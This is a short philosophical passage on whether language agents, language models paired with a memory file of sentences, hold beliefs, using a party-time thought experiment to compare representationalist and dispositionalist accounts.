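A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a memory, often a file of ordinary sentences that it consults when it makes plans. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents do well by the standards of several theories of belief, including representationalism and versions of dispositionalism that, unlike Schwitzgebel's, don't require experience.

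These agents are an unusually clear case because their memory file contains written sentences, which nobody will find in a brain. Suppose the file contains "The party starts at five", and the agent invites guests for five and orders food to arrive at half past four. A programmer can check whether the sentence is in the file and see exactly when the agent retrieves it. If she tells the agent to ignore its memory, the sentence stays in the file but the agent stops planning for five. On either theory, having the sentence in the file is not enough for the agent to believe that the party starts at five.

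Suppose instead that she trains the same fact into the model's weights and then deletes the sentence, and the agent keeps planning for five. A dispositionalist will say that the agent has kept its belief* but that what underlies it has changed. A representationalist can say that one representation has replaced another with the same content. To find the new representation, she will have to look for whatever now makes the agent plan for five.
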